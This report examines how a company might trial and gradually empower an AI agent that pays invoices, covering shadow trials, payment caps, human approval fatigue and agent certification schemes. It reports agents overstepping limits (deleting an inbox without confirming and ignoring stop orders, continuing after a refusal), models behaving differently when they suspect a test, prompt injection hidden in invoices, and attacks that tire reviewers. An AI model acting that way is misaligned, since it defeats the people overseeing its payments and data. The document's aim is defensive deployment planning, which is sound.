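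Silent trials can also compare predictions with actual outcomes, which are a better reference than a person's opinion. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last. For six months the hospital hid the predictions from clinicians, then compared them with the actual lengths of stay. The invoice company has outcomes like that for only some invoices, such as those that lead to a credit note.

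Published evidence on shadow-mode trials is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) screened 628 records and found 18 empirical studies of how medical AI performs or is managed after development. It names three that involved silent or shadow running. One of these tracked a model's accuracy, hospital admissions and the rates of positive and contaminated samples to judge whether the model needed correcting. Other studies among the 18 measured false alarms, technical failures, extra workload and users' feedback. The paper also cites a review of silent trials by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found large differences in terminology and reporting and no formal guidance.

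A successful silent trial doesn't show that acting on the system's output will help anyone. *AI as an intervention* makes this point for medicine, where a prediction can be accurate and still not improve treatment. In *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, the silent phase measures things like missing data, response times and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for. Later studies, in which clinicians can see the model's output, measure how much they rely on it and how often they overrule it.

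Most of this experience comes from models that produce a score or a label, so there were no writes to intercept. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* counted 103 studies that relied mainly on benchmarks, 38 that used simulations and 30 that used past clinical data, but only six pilot deployments. The invoice company can learn from medicine why live data matter, but much less about how to keep an agent running in shadow mode after its first action.

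### Published trials of business agents

Every published shadow trial of a business agent seems to lack at least one of three things: a stated number of live cases, a setup that hides the agent's answers from staff, or a reported error rate.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that audits delivery documents. During 22 days of deployment, human auditors continued to review every case, which supplied correct answers without extra work. The system's accuracy on three test sets was between 74% and 82%, allowing for sampling error. But the auditors had the system's answers for reference, so their judgements weren't independent. The deployed system was also 1,193 lines of ordinary code that made no calls to an AI model, so it wasn't an agent while in use.

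Adaptive's trial is much closer to the invoice company's. Experts settle disagreements between the shadow system and the live records, and Adaptive can replay about 4,000 bills in roughly eight hours to compare versions. Adaptive reports that accuracy in assigning cost codes more than tripled in the first month. It doesn't give the starting figure, so the rise could be from 10% to a little over 30%, or from 30% to over 90%.

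Other vendors describe live pilots without calling them shadow trials. Levi (2026), in *How C3 AI’s Finance Team Automated Invoice Triage Inside Its SOX Controls*, says that C3 AI's auditors approved its invoice agent only after it had processed real invoices correctly. Levi doesn't say how many invoices, and the post still contains a note suggesting that the author add a number there.

SAPinsider gives more figures for Lexitas, a litigation support company that matches 2,500 payment lines a day to invoices. After a pilot that began in November 2025, its agents handle 46% of the payments, including 30% without human involvement. These figures don't measure how much of the agents' work is correct.

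### Whether the agent suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before deployment and reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, as Anthropic found when it audited Claude Mythos 5.2, which complicates any trial. Live invoices should help, because nobody wrote them as a test. The important comparison is between how often the agent suspects a test in the trial and how often it will in real use. Williams and colleagues found that models given real conversations suspected a test about as often as they did in production, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

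That result may not hold once the agent starts using tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) treats simulated tool results as a defining difference between an audit and real use. An invoice agent might notice that confirmations arrive instantly, or that its payments never reach the ledger. Using real invoices removes most clues that the agent is in a trial until the first payment is intercepted, but the fake reply can then supply new ones. This is another reason to judge the first action separately. The instructions and tool names shouldn't mention a trial either.

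An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters less for ordinary bookkeeping, since there's no obvious reason it would make the agent read a freight surcharge more accurately. It matters more when testing whether the agent would exceed its authority, because an agent that expects to be watched may behave better than one that doesn't.

### Privacy, cost and the clerks

A trial that changes nothing can still expose data. The agent reads suppliers' bank details, and an invoice from a sole trader can include a home address. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from their conversations and left out business customers, but the invoice company can't remove the names and account numbers that its agent must check. A cloned database contains the same data as the original, so it needs the same protection.

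The agent can also send information out while reading. If it searches the web to check whether a supplier has merged, the search engine receives the supplier's name. An instruction hidden in an invoice could cause the agent to send out something more sensitive over the same connection. The company therefore has to restrict where the agent may look as well as what it may change. According to SAPinsider, no payment data leave Lexitas's environment, and none are used to train outside models.

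Medical trials can need approval even when patients never notice them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that American studies in shadow mode typically qualify for a faster ethics review, but the review board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device. The researchers must also check for bias across groups of patients. An accounts department has no such board, so somebody should at least check whether the agent refers invoices from small or foreign suppliers more often than those from other suppliers.

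The company pays for the agent during the trial and saves nothing, because the clerks still do all the work. At €0.50 an invoice, 38 days cost €7,600. The reviewers' time may be the larger expense. If two people each need 15 minutes per invoice, settling the 24 disagreements takes 12 hours, and reviewing all 304 awkward invoices takes 152 hours. A simple program can compare the routine payments, so people only need to check the ones that differ.

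The clerks can distort the results without meaning to. If they see the agent's answer first, some will copy it, and the agreement rate will rise without the agent improving. If they know the reviewers will check their work, they may take more care than usual. The company should tell them about the trial and promise not to use it to rate them, because a clerk who fears blame has a reason to hide mistakes.

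Clerks also correct errors that no procedure mentions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, lists exposing these corrections as one benefit of shadow mode. A clerk may know, for instance, that one supplier always leaves the last digit off the order number, and add it without thinking. The agent receives the uncorrected invoice, finds no matching order and refers it to a person. The company can then give the agent the missing rule or ask the supplier to fix its invoices.

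## Granting permissions in stages

Once the agent has done well in shadow mode, the company must decide what the agent may do in the live system. In the final step of GitHub's rollout, the workflow starts writing directly to the live system. That step is too large for an agent that pays people, but the company can divide it into four smaller ones.

At first the agent only drafts the payment, and a clerk enters it. Next the agent enters the payment, but no money moves until a clerk approves it. Then the agent pays matching invoices of up to €500 without approval, while clerks approve the larger ones. Finally it pays any matching invoice within the company's €10,000 limit, and reviewers check a sample afterwards.

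| Step | Evidence needed first | Who signs | What sends the agent back | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | Acceptance test and shadow trial met their pass marks | Accounts manager | Drafts fall below the pass marks | The agent's login can't create payments |
| Act after approval | A trial in a cloned system showed that it enters each payment once, even when confirmation is late | Finance director | It tries to pay without approval, or clerks miss planted errors | The payment system holds each payment until a clerk releases it |
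| Act alone up to €500 | Independent checks keep small payments within the pass mark; IT has practised stopping the agent | Finance director and head of security | One payment to a wrong account, or a new model or tool | The payment system refuses larger payments, new accounts and anything above a daily total |
| Act alone up to €10,000, with sampled review | Failure rate below 0.05%, with plenty of large invoices among the cases | Finance director, after an auditor's report | Two errors in a month's samples, or any trigger from the step before | As above, with higher limits |

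The clerks' approvals shouldn't count as independent checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. If a clerk approves 5,000 payments in a row, the agent may be very good, or the clerk may have stopped reading them. The shadow trial is better evidence because the clerks didn't see the agent's answers.

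### A separate permission for each kind of action

The company should grant each stage of permission for one kind of action at a time, not for the agent as a whole. The agent might look up suppliers and pay small matching invoices without approval, but need approval to send an email rejecting an invoice, and only draft a suggestion about a freight surcharge. It never gets permission to change bank details, however well it does everything else.

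OpenAI makes the same distinction within a single connected service, where searching records, changing them and sending them outside the business carry different risks. A business that approves "the accounts system" as one item may approve all three without noticing.

The agent should gain permission for irreversible actions most slowly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That figure is much less reassuring for this agent than for agents in general, because nearly every invoice ends in a payment or an email.

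### Why the limit belongs in the payment system

An agent can misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when told to.

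OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the invoice company, that means the payment system rejects a €501 payment whatever the agent has concluded about the invoice. The system must also check every payment as it happens. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in four other countries, warns that attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision if software checks permissions only at start-up.

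A second AI model that reviews the agent's actions is useful but can't replace the limit. Yan built a reviewer that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and then applied a person's rules. In a simulation where the rule was "never", the reviewer let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. OpenAI would use such reviewers to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically.

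When an agent's permissions are reduced, the system that enforces its limit has to apply the change. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, since a login it has already obtained may keep working after the task ends. The IT department therefore has to withdraw the permission and confirm that the payment system now rejects the agent's requests.

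An agent may also continue after a person refuses its request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of the agent's requests, but it continued by another approach. If a clerk refuses to pay an invoice, the payment system should block the agent from paying any amount of it until a person reopens the invoice.

### What the agent can reach and what it can complete

OpenAI offers three ways to describe how much harm an agent could do. An agent's *reachable surface* is everything available to it, including data, systems, actions and places it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still do with all the controls working. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can produce before an independent decision is needed.

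The difference matters at the third step, where the agent can make payments of up to €500 on its own. If the payment system has no daily limit, a manipulated agent could send €500 payments one after another until somebody noticed. Suppose the company's small invoices normally add up to €30,000 a day, and the payment system stops the agent at €40,000. The maximum completed effect is then €40,000.

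An agent can also disclose information outside the company. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. A person can approve or reject each reply, but by then the agent has already read the cases and could disclose the data by another route. The shadow trial's restrictions on outside connections should therefore stay in place from the first step of the ladder.

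OpenAI recommends that companies use an "expansion gate" before they increase an agent's reach. The security team writes down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. OpenAI also recommends response drills before broad autonomy, and prefers temporary permissions to permanent ones. The €500 permission could, for example, expire after three months unless the finance director renews it.

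However, the gate has no pass mark. A team could complete all the paperwork for an agent that pays one invoice in 20 incorrectly, so the company has to add the failure rate from its own tests.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case that a low failure rate wouldn't have prevented. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent.

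The Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice probably rules out any agent that handles bank details. A company that uses one anyway is relying on its limits to make a sensitive job less risky, which is reasonable at €500 a payment but much less so at €10,000.

### From a failure rate to a daily loss

A cap on each payment converts a failure rate into money. Suppose the company's tests put the failure rate below 1%, the agent makes 400 payments a day, and none exceeds €500. If a failure costs no more than the cap, then

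expected daily loss ≤ 0.01 × 400 × €500 = €2,000

That loss would total €500,000 over 250 working days, but only if every invoice were worth the full €500 and the company recovered nothing. At this step the agent pays only routine invoices, for which its pass mark is 0.1%. Applying that rate to the 392 routine invoices lowers the bound on the loss to €196 a day.

By the same formula, a higher cap requires much more evidence. If the finance director will tolerate an expected loss of €2,000 a day, a €500 cap requires a failure rate below 1%, and demonstrating that takes 299 test cases without a failure. A €10,000 cap requires a rate below 0.05%, which takes 5,990. The company receives that many routine invoices in 16 working days, but if most are small, testing on them reveals little about how the agent handles an invoice for a €9,000 machine part.

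The calculation leaves a lot out:

- A failure can cost more than the payment. A supplier that the agent wrongly refuses to pay may stop delivering, and a leaked bank account number has no cap.
- The bound comes from a test with 95% confidence, so the true failure rate could be higher.
- It assumes one payment per invoice. An agent that pays twice can exceed it.
- It doesn't apply to a thief, who will repeat whatever works.
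- It describes an average day. If a software fault made all 400 payments wrong, the company could lose €200,000, or €40,000 if the daily total worked.

The average also holds only while the failure rate stays at the level measured in testing, so somebody has to keep measuring it. If reviewers check 40 random payments a day and the failure rate jumps to 5%, they have an 87% chance of finding an error on the first day. If it rises only to 1%, the chance is 33% a day.

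The two-error trigger in the ladder's last row allows for an occasional chance error. Reviewers check 840 payments over 21 working days. That sample would contain two or more errors in about 7% of months at the permitted error rate of 0.05%, and in about 92% if the rate had risen to 0.5%.

### Two meanings of "level 4"

Vendors and policy writers often describe an agent's independence with a number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales that measure the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role, so the same number can mean different things on different scales.

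CoSAI's framework adapts the scale for self-driving cars into six levels of autonomy, from L0, where the agent only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them only afterwards. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA describes four unnumbered degrees of human involvement. The invoice agent fits these scales roughly as follows.

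| Invoice agent | CoSAI | Feng and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | L0 | L1, operator | Agent proposes, human operates |
| Act after approval | L2 | L4, approver | Agent and human collaborate |
| Act alone up to €500 | L3 or L4 | L4, approver | Agent operates, human approves |
| Act alone with sampled review | L4 | L4 or L5, observer | Agent operates, human observes |

An agent that waits for a clerk before every payment can be L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the clerk only approves, but it is L2 on CoSAI's. A buyer who hears that a product is "level 4" should ask which scale the level comes from.

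An agent's level may also change between the demonstration and live use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, enterprise agents operate at L1 or L2 while a customer is designing them and at L3 to L5 once deployed.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. They propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would then run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the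 developer would have to renew it.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues would first run it without help, then add more human involvement each round until it reached a chosen success rate. This suits an agent that knows when to ask for help, but it is a poor fit for one that confidently pays the wrong supplier. That agent would fail the first round and the testers would give it more help, even though the problem was that it acted alone. The certificate would also describe how the agent behaves, not whether it pays correctly. A payment system that releases money only with a clerk's approval would give the invoice company firmer assurance about that behavior.

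### Whether responsibility moves with autonomy

CoSAI uses its levels to divide accountability. At L0 and L1, the organisation using the agent is primarily accountable for everything the agent does. At L2 and L3, accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application developer, which has to build the approval steps or guardrails. At L4 and L5, the agent vendor shares that accountability.

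However, IMDA's framework states that "humans must remain accountable", and British consumer guidance makes a business responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. Neither official document reduces the deployer's responsibility as the agent becomes more independent. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in deployers being held responsible, also writes that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

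The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because CoSAI mainly asks which company should have built and maintained a control that failed, while regulators want to know who answers to the person harmed. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the right supplier will still demand payment from the invoice company, which can then make a claim against the vendor if its contract allows. CoSAI recommends accountability clauses in vendors' contracts for L5, but vendors' standard terms usually make the customer responsible.

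On its own, CoSAI's rule would also create a bad incentive. The invoice company decides when to promote the agent, so it could shed responsibility just by giving the agent more freedom. CoSAI partly prevents this by keeping the organisation accountable for setting the agent's boundaries, for escalation and for providing ways to intervene. It also wants organisations to review the level of any agent at L3 or above every quarter. The company should assume that it is responsible for the decision to promote, whatever it agrees with the vendor about the software.

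### What people do when an agent asks

Most of the evidence on approval comes from programmers, and it isn't encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

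Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with its own reviewer. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, and an accounts clerk who will have to explain a missing €9,000 may well be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since a clerk who approves every invoice would see more than 50 prompts early in the morning.

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's February data, new users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed, and it argues against rules that require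 approval of every action.

That conclusion doesn't apply well to payments. A programmer can watch the agent work, run the code and undo a change, but a clerk can't interrupt a payment that has already left the bank. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, while checking an agent's work in finance may take significant effort.

Yan's experiment is closer to office work. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

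Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. A second group, which reviewed only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, blocked 53.9%. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's after statistical adjustment. Most of its rules (114 of 140) required the assistant to ask for approval. When the assistant asked about an excessive action, this group approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group.

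Yan's study was a short simulation with no real money, and Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment. Still, an "ask the clerk" rule leaves the decision for later, when the clerk may be in a hurry. The rule should be "never" where the finance director already knows the answer is no, as with bank details.

### Whether to keep the approval step

If a clerk spends 90 seconds on each approval, 400 invoices a day take ten hours, which is longer than one person's working day. Yan's first group spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. A clerk working at that speed would finish all 400 in 53 minutes, but would hardly have time to compare each invoice with the order and the delivery record.

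There is still a good case for having people approve an agent's actions. In Yan's experiment, asking participants about every action blocked the most overreach, and they still allowed 94% of the actions the task required. A clerk may know about a supplier's recent merger when that information hasn't reached the agent or its automated reviewer. People also take some requests seriously. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

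A better agent makes the clerk's job duller. If the agent gets one routine invoice in 1,000 wrong, the clerk has to find about two bad payments a week among nearly 2,000 good ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a reviewer who has approved hundreds of harmless actions also approves a malicious one, while a reviewer who gets five requests reads them all. This comes from modelling, not a study of people, but Anthropic's testers behaved much as the model would predict.

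Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. The clerk should therefore see the original invoice, the amount and the destination account, not just the agent's summary of them.

If approval prompts become too annoying, people bypass them. A quarter of interactive sessions with Anthropic's coding agent started with permission checks bypassed. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviewed five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts was often an AI reviewer that users had little or no control over.

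As a third option, the invoice company can set hard limits in its own payment system and use its clerks where they are most useful. Spending 15 minutes on each of the eight awkward invoices and three minutes on each of 40 sampled payments would take four hours. That is less than half the time needed to approve everything at 90 seconds each, and it gives far more attention to the cases that need it. Checking larger payments would add to this time until the agent reached the last step.

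For the approvals that remain, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, flagging low-quality approvals, rotating staff between tasks, and choosing reviewers with the right expertise. The Singapore Consensus describes a stronger form of approval in Amazon's agent platform, where the person can change an action's details or add context before it runs. A clerk could then correct a wrong amount instead of only accepting or rejecting the action.

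IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. A clerk who never overrides the agent may have an excellent agent or may not be checking its work, so the company also needs to plant errors, as Anthropic did. It could add a false payment to the queue about once a day and set the payment system to block it if a clerk approves it. If the clerks catch all of the first 30 false payments, they are probably missing fewer than one such error in ten. If they miss several, the company should return the agent to drafting, where a clerk has to enter each payment and is more likely to look at it.

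## What outside certificates and testers attest

Planted errors, sampled reviews and weeks of trials take staff time, so the invoice company may be glad if its vendor already has a certificate. In November 2026 BlackLine, which sells software to finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the AIUC-1 certificate, as Bramwell reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Such a platform is probably about as similar to the invoice agent as any certified product.

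AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, launched in 2025 by an American start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). It is voluntary, unlike the conformity assessment that EU law will require for recruitment systems.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the text of the standard. AIUC filed the response in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The 15 July version of the standard has 51 active requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Most require the vendor to have a safeguard, a plan or a policy. For example, the vendor should keep each customer's data separate, stop the agent from using tools beyond its intended scope, and log what the agent does.

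Some requirements are optional, and which ones apply depends on what the agent can do. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of AIUC's registry, tests for invented facts are mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. AIUC's filing treats the following as optional:

- flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review
- letting users pause, stop or redirect the agent
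- documenting which security duties belong to the platform and which to the deployer

Human approval for sensitive tool calls is also only a supplemental control, so an agent could earn the certificate without the approval step that the invoice company relies on. This makes some sense because the standard also covers agents that only answer questions, but a company that lets an agent pay people should check which options its vendor selected.

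Six requirements call for tests by outsiders, each at least every three months.

| Requirement | What the outsiders test | What it might mean for an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to attacks such as prompt injection | A hidden instruction in a supplier's PDF |
| C010 | Harmful outputs, such as angry, biased or deceptive replies | An abusive email to a supplier |
| C011 | Outputs outside the agent's scope | Medical advice to a clerk |
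| C012 | Other high-risk outputs on the vendor's own list of risks | A second payment to a merged supplier, if the vendor listed it |
| D002 | Invented facts | A delivery that never happened |
| D004 | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope | A change to a supplier's bank details |

C012 comes closest to a test of the company's workflow. But the tests follow a list of risks the vendor draws up, so they will include the double payment only if someone at the vendor thought of it.

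For two requirements, on cyberattacks and on weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is the model developer's own test results. Few vendors could run better tests, so accepting the developer's results is reasonable. However, a buyer who reads both the developer's system card and the vendor's certificate may count the same test twice.

### Who sets the scope and runs the tests

Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, first agrees with its client on which product or agent to assess. According to an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website by an author from Schellman, another audit firm, AIUC's staff then help the vendor fix any gaps, and AIUC attacks the agent in a series of technical tests. The auditor then reviews production code, configuration and logs, as Sensiba explains, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material.

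The certificate is valid for 12 months, and the vendor must pass a technical test every quarter to keep it, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a blog post by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. AIUC has published no procedure for agents that fail a test, so Mindgard advises vendors to ask their auditor. Between quarterly tests, the invoice company's agent would handle about 25,000 invoices, 500 of them awkward.

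Mindgard says the attack library has more than 5,000 scenarios, including prompt injections, misuse of tools and attempts to extract data. Human testers also try chains of attacks that a script would miss. Many scenarios are variants of one technique, such as the same injection in several languages, so the count overstates the variety of attacks. An agent that withstood all of them might still not know how to handle a routine business task, such as processing a freight surcharge.

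In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has much discretion over which agent, tools and data flows to include. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions, agent, tools and data flows are in scope. A scope as vague as "the agent", Zeltser warns, usually means that the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. Buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

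### What a buyer may conclude

Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, holds the AIUC-1 certificate. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* lists the usual risks of customer service, including data leakage, invented answers, unsafe tool calls and weak escalation to a person. The list doesn't specify which model version and connected tools the testers examined, so a buyer would have to read the audit report to find out.

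UiPath, which sells automation software, is another holder. Aguardic, a compliance vendor, writes that UiPath put its "AI products" through more than 2,000 scenarios and that Schellman was the auditor. "AI products" could mean one agent or a whole catalogue, and a buyer needs to know which.

Suppose the invoice company connected Fin to its payment system and gave it the accounts manual. From the certificate, the company could reasonably conclude that outsiders had attacked the agent in a customer-service setting, and that Intercom kept logs and had a plan for failures. It could also be somewhat reassured about how well Intercom separates its customers' data, which a buyer can hardly test from outside. But it could conclude nothing about payments, because it added the payment connection itself and the testers never saw it.

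BlackLine's certificate should be more informative, since its product is built for finance work. The company would still have to ask which BlackLine agents the audit covered and whether the tested tool calls included a payment. Whatever the answers, the audit would not have tested the eight awkward invoices a day.

Aguardic goes much further and writes that AIUC-1 "validates that your agents actually do what they're supposed to do". AIUC, which sells the certificates, doesn't claim this. It told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled in the buyer's environment. It asked the Board to tell banks to validate each use themselves, and wrote that the bank, not the assessor or the tool provider, decides whether the risk is acceptable. A finance director should probably read AIUC's statement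 before the certificate.

The certificate may still save work. According to the notes for *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, the audit report is 100 pages long and replaces about 70% of the back-and-forth over vendor questionnaires. The 70% figure comes from people who sell the service, but a company with no security team would struggle to ask half of those questions on its own.

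### One company writes, tests, certifies and insures

AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that hold them. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which charge the companies they rate. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC also helps vendors close their gaps before it tests them, so it has some stake in whether its own advice works.

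AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. A rating agency, by contrast, could collect its fee and leave the losses to investors.

The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policies, sets the prices and arranges the cover, while a licensed insurer pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission, possibly with a bonus when claims are low. Suppose a vendor pays a premium of €100,000, and the arranger keeps €20,000 of it plus a €5,000 bonus in a year with few claims. A claim of €1 million then costs the insurer €1 million and the arranger €5,000. The arranger may also lose the insurer's business, which could matter much more, but it still has a weaker incentive than the insurer to keep claims low.

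The incentive is also limited to losses that the policy covers. Suppliers' standard terms usually make the customer responsible for wrong payments. Under such terms, a double payment costs the invoice company money but may never become a claim against the vendor. The vendor's insurer would therefore have good reason to test for leaked data but much less reason to test for duplicate invoices. A policy that paid the deployer directly would change this, so the company should ask who can claim and for what.

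One advantage of having AIUC do all the technical testing is that vendors can't shop around for a lenient tester. They do choose their auditors, and Zeltser worries that audit firms compete for repeat business by promising a quick and easy audit. But with a single tester, a gap in AIUC's test scenarios would affect every certificate. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

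None of this shows that any agent received a certificate it didn't deserve. Data on what share of agents fail the tests, and on how losses from certified agents compare with losses from similar uncertified ones, would help settle the dispute.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

Vendors often show buyers two older kinds of document, which cover the company behind the agent more than the agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. An auditor might check that the vendor assesses risks before a release and that someone is responsible for fixing any problems found. A well-managed vendor is more likely to make a good agent, but a vendor can follow every procedure and still sell an agent that misreads credit notes.

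SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. It always covers security, and the provider can choose to add other categories, such as confidentiality and processing integrity. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Even with this category included, the report covers the controls the provider has described, not whether invoices are handled according to the customer's accounts manual. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 doesn't cover the agent-specific risks that AIUC-1 addresses.

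| Document | What the outsider examines | Who oversees the outsider | What it leaves open for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages its AI work | Accreditation bodies | Whether this agent works |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over its service | The American accountants' institute, AICPA | How the agent behaves under attack or with unclear instructions |
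| AIUC-1 certificate | Safeguards on a named agent, and its response to attacks | AIUC | Whether the agent pays this company's invoices correctly |

The word "accredited" can be misleading here. BSI, the British standards company, is accredited by American, Dutch and British bodies to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC (2025) has published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that do this work. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, but those accreditations are for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard. AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1. Schellman also does both kinds of work. A buyer who sees an accredited auditor's name on an AIUC-1 report should ask who granted the accreditation and for which standard.

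### The search for an official scheme

AIUC-1 gained some established partners in 2026. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit and one of the standard's technical contributors, began letting certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. In October the AICPA joined AIUC in offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 examinations. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation.

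The AICPA's involvement is the most significant of these steps, because the AICPA governs SOC 2 and doesn't depend on AIUC for its authority. But examining both the vendor's controls and its agent still doesn't cover the customer's workflow.

Official bodies are further behind. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, set up a focus group in July to keep agents identifiable and under human control, as Constantin reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026). NIST, the American standards institute, has an initiative on agent standards. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was still exploring how to support a high-quality market for outside AI assurance. By early December 2026, none of these efforts seems to have produced an official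 standard for certifying agents, and no national accreditation body seems to oversee agent certifiers as such bodies oversee certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Outside testers for one application

A company can also hire outsiders to test the agent it plans to use. In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that were deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The sandbox that followed, described in IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), also pairs deployers with testers. It accepts applications that are live or about to go live, and it excludes tests of the underlying model. Testers must show that they can distinguish testing an application from testing a model.

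The testing firm runs the tests on its own systems or on those of the company that built or deployed the application. IMDA supplies a starter kit that covers four common risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Participants are also supposed to consider the risks of their own use, such as financial harm, unfair treatment of customers, too little human oversight, or breaches of the company's internal rules.

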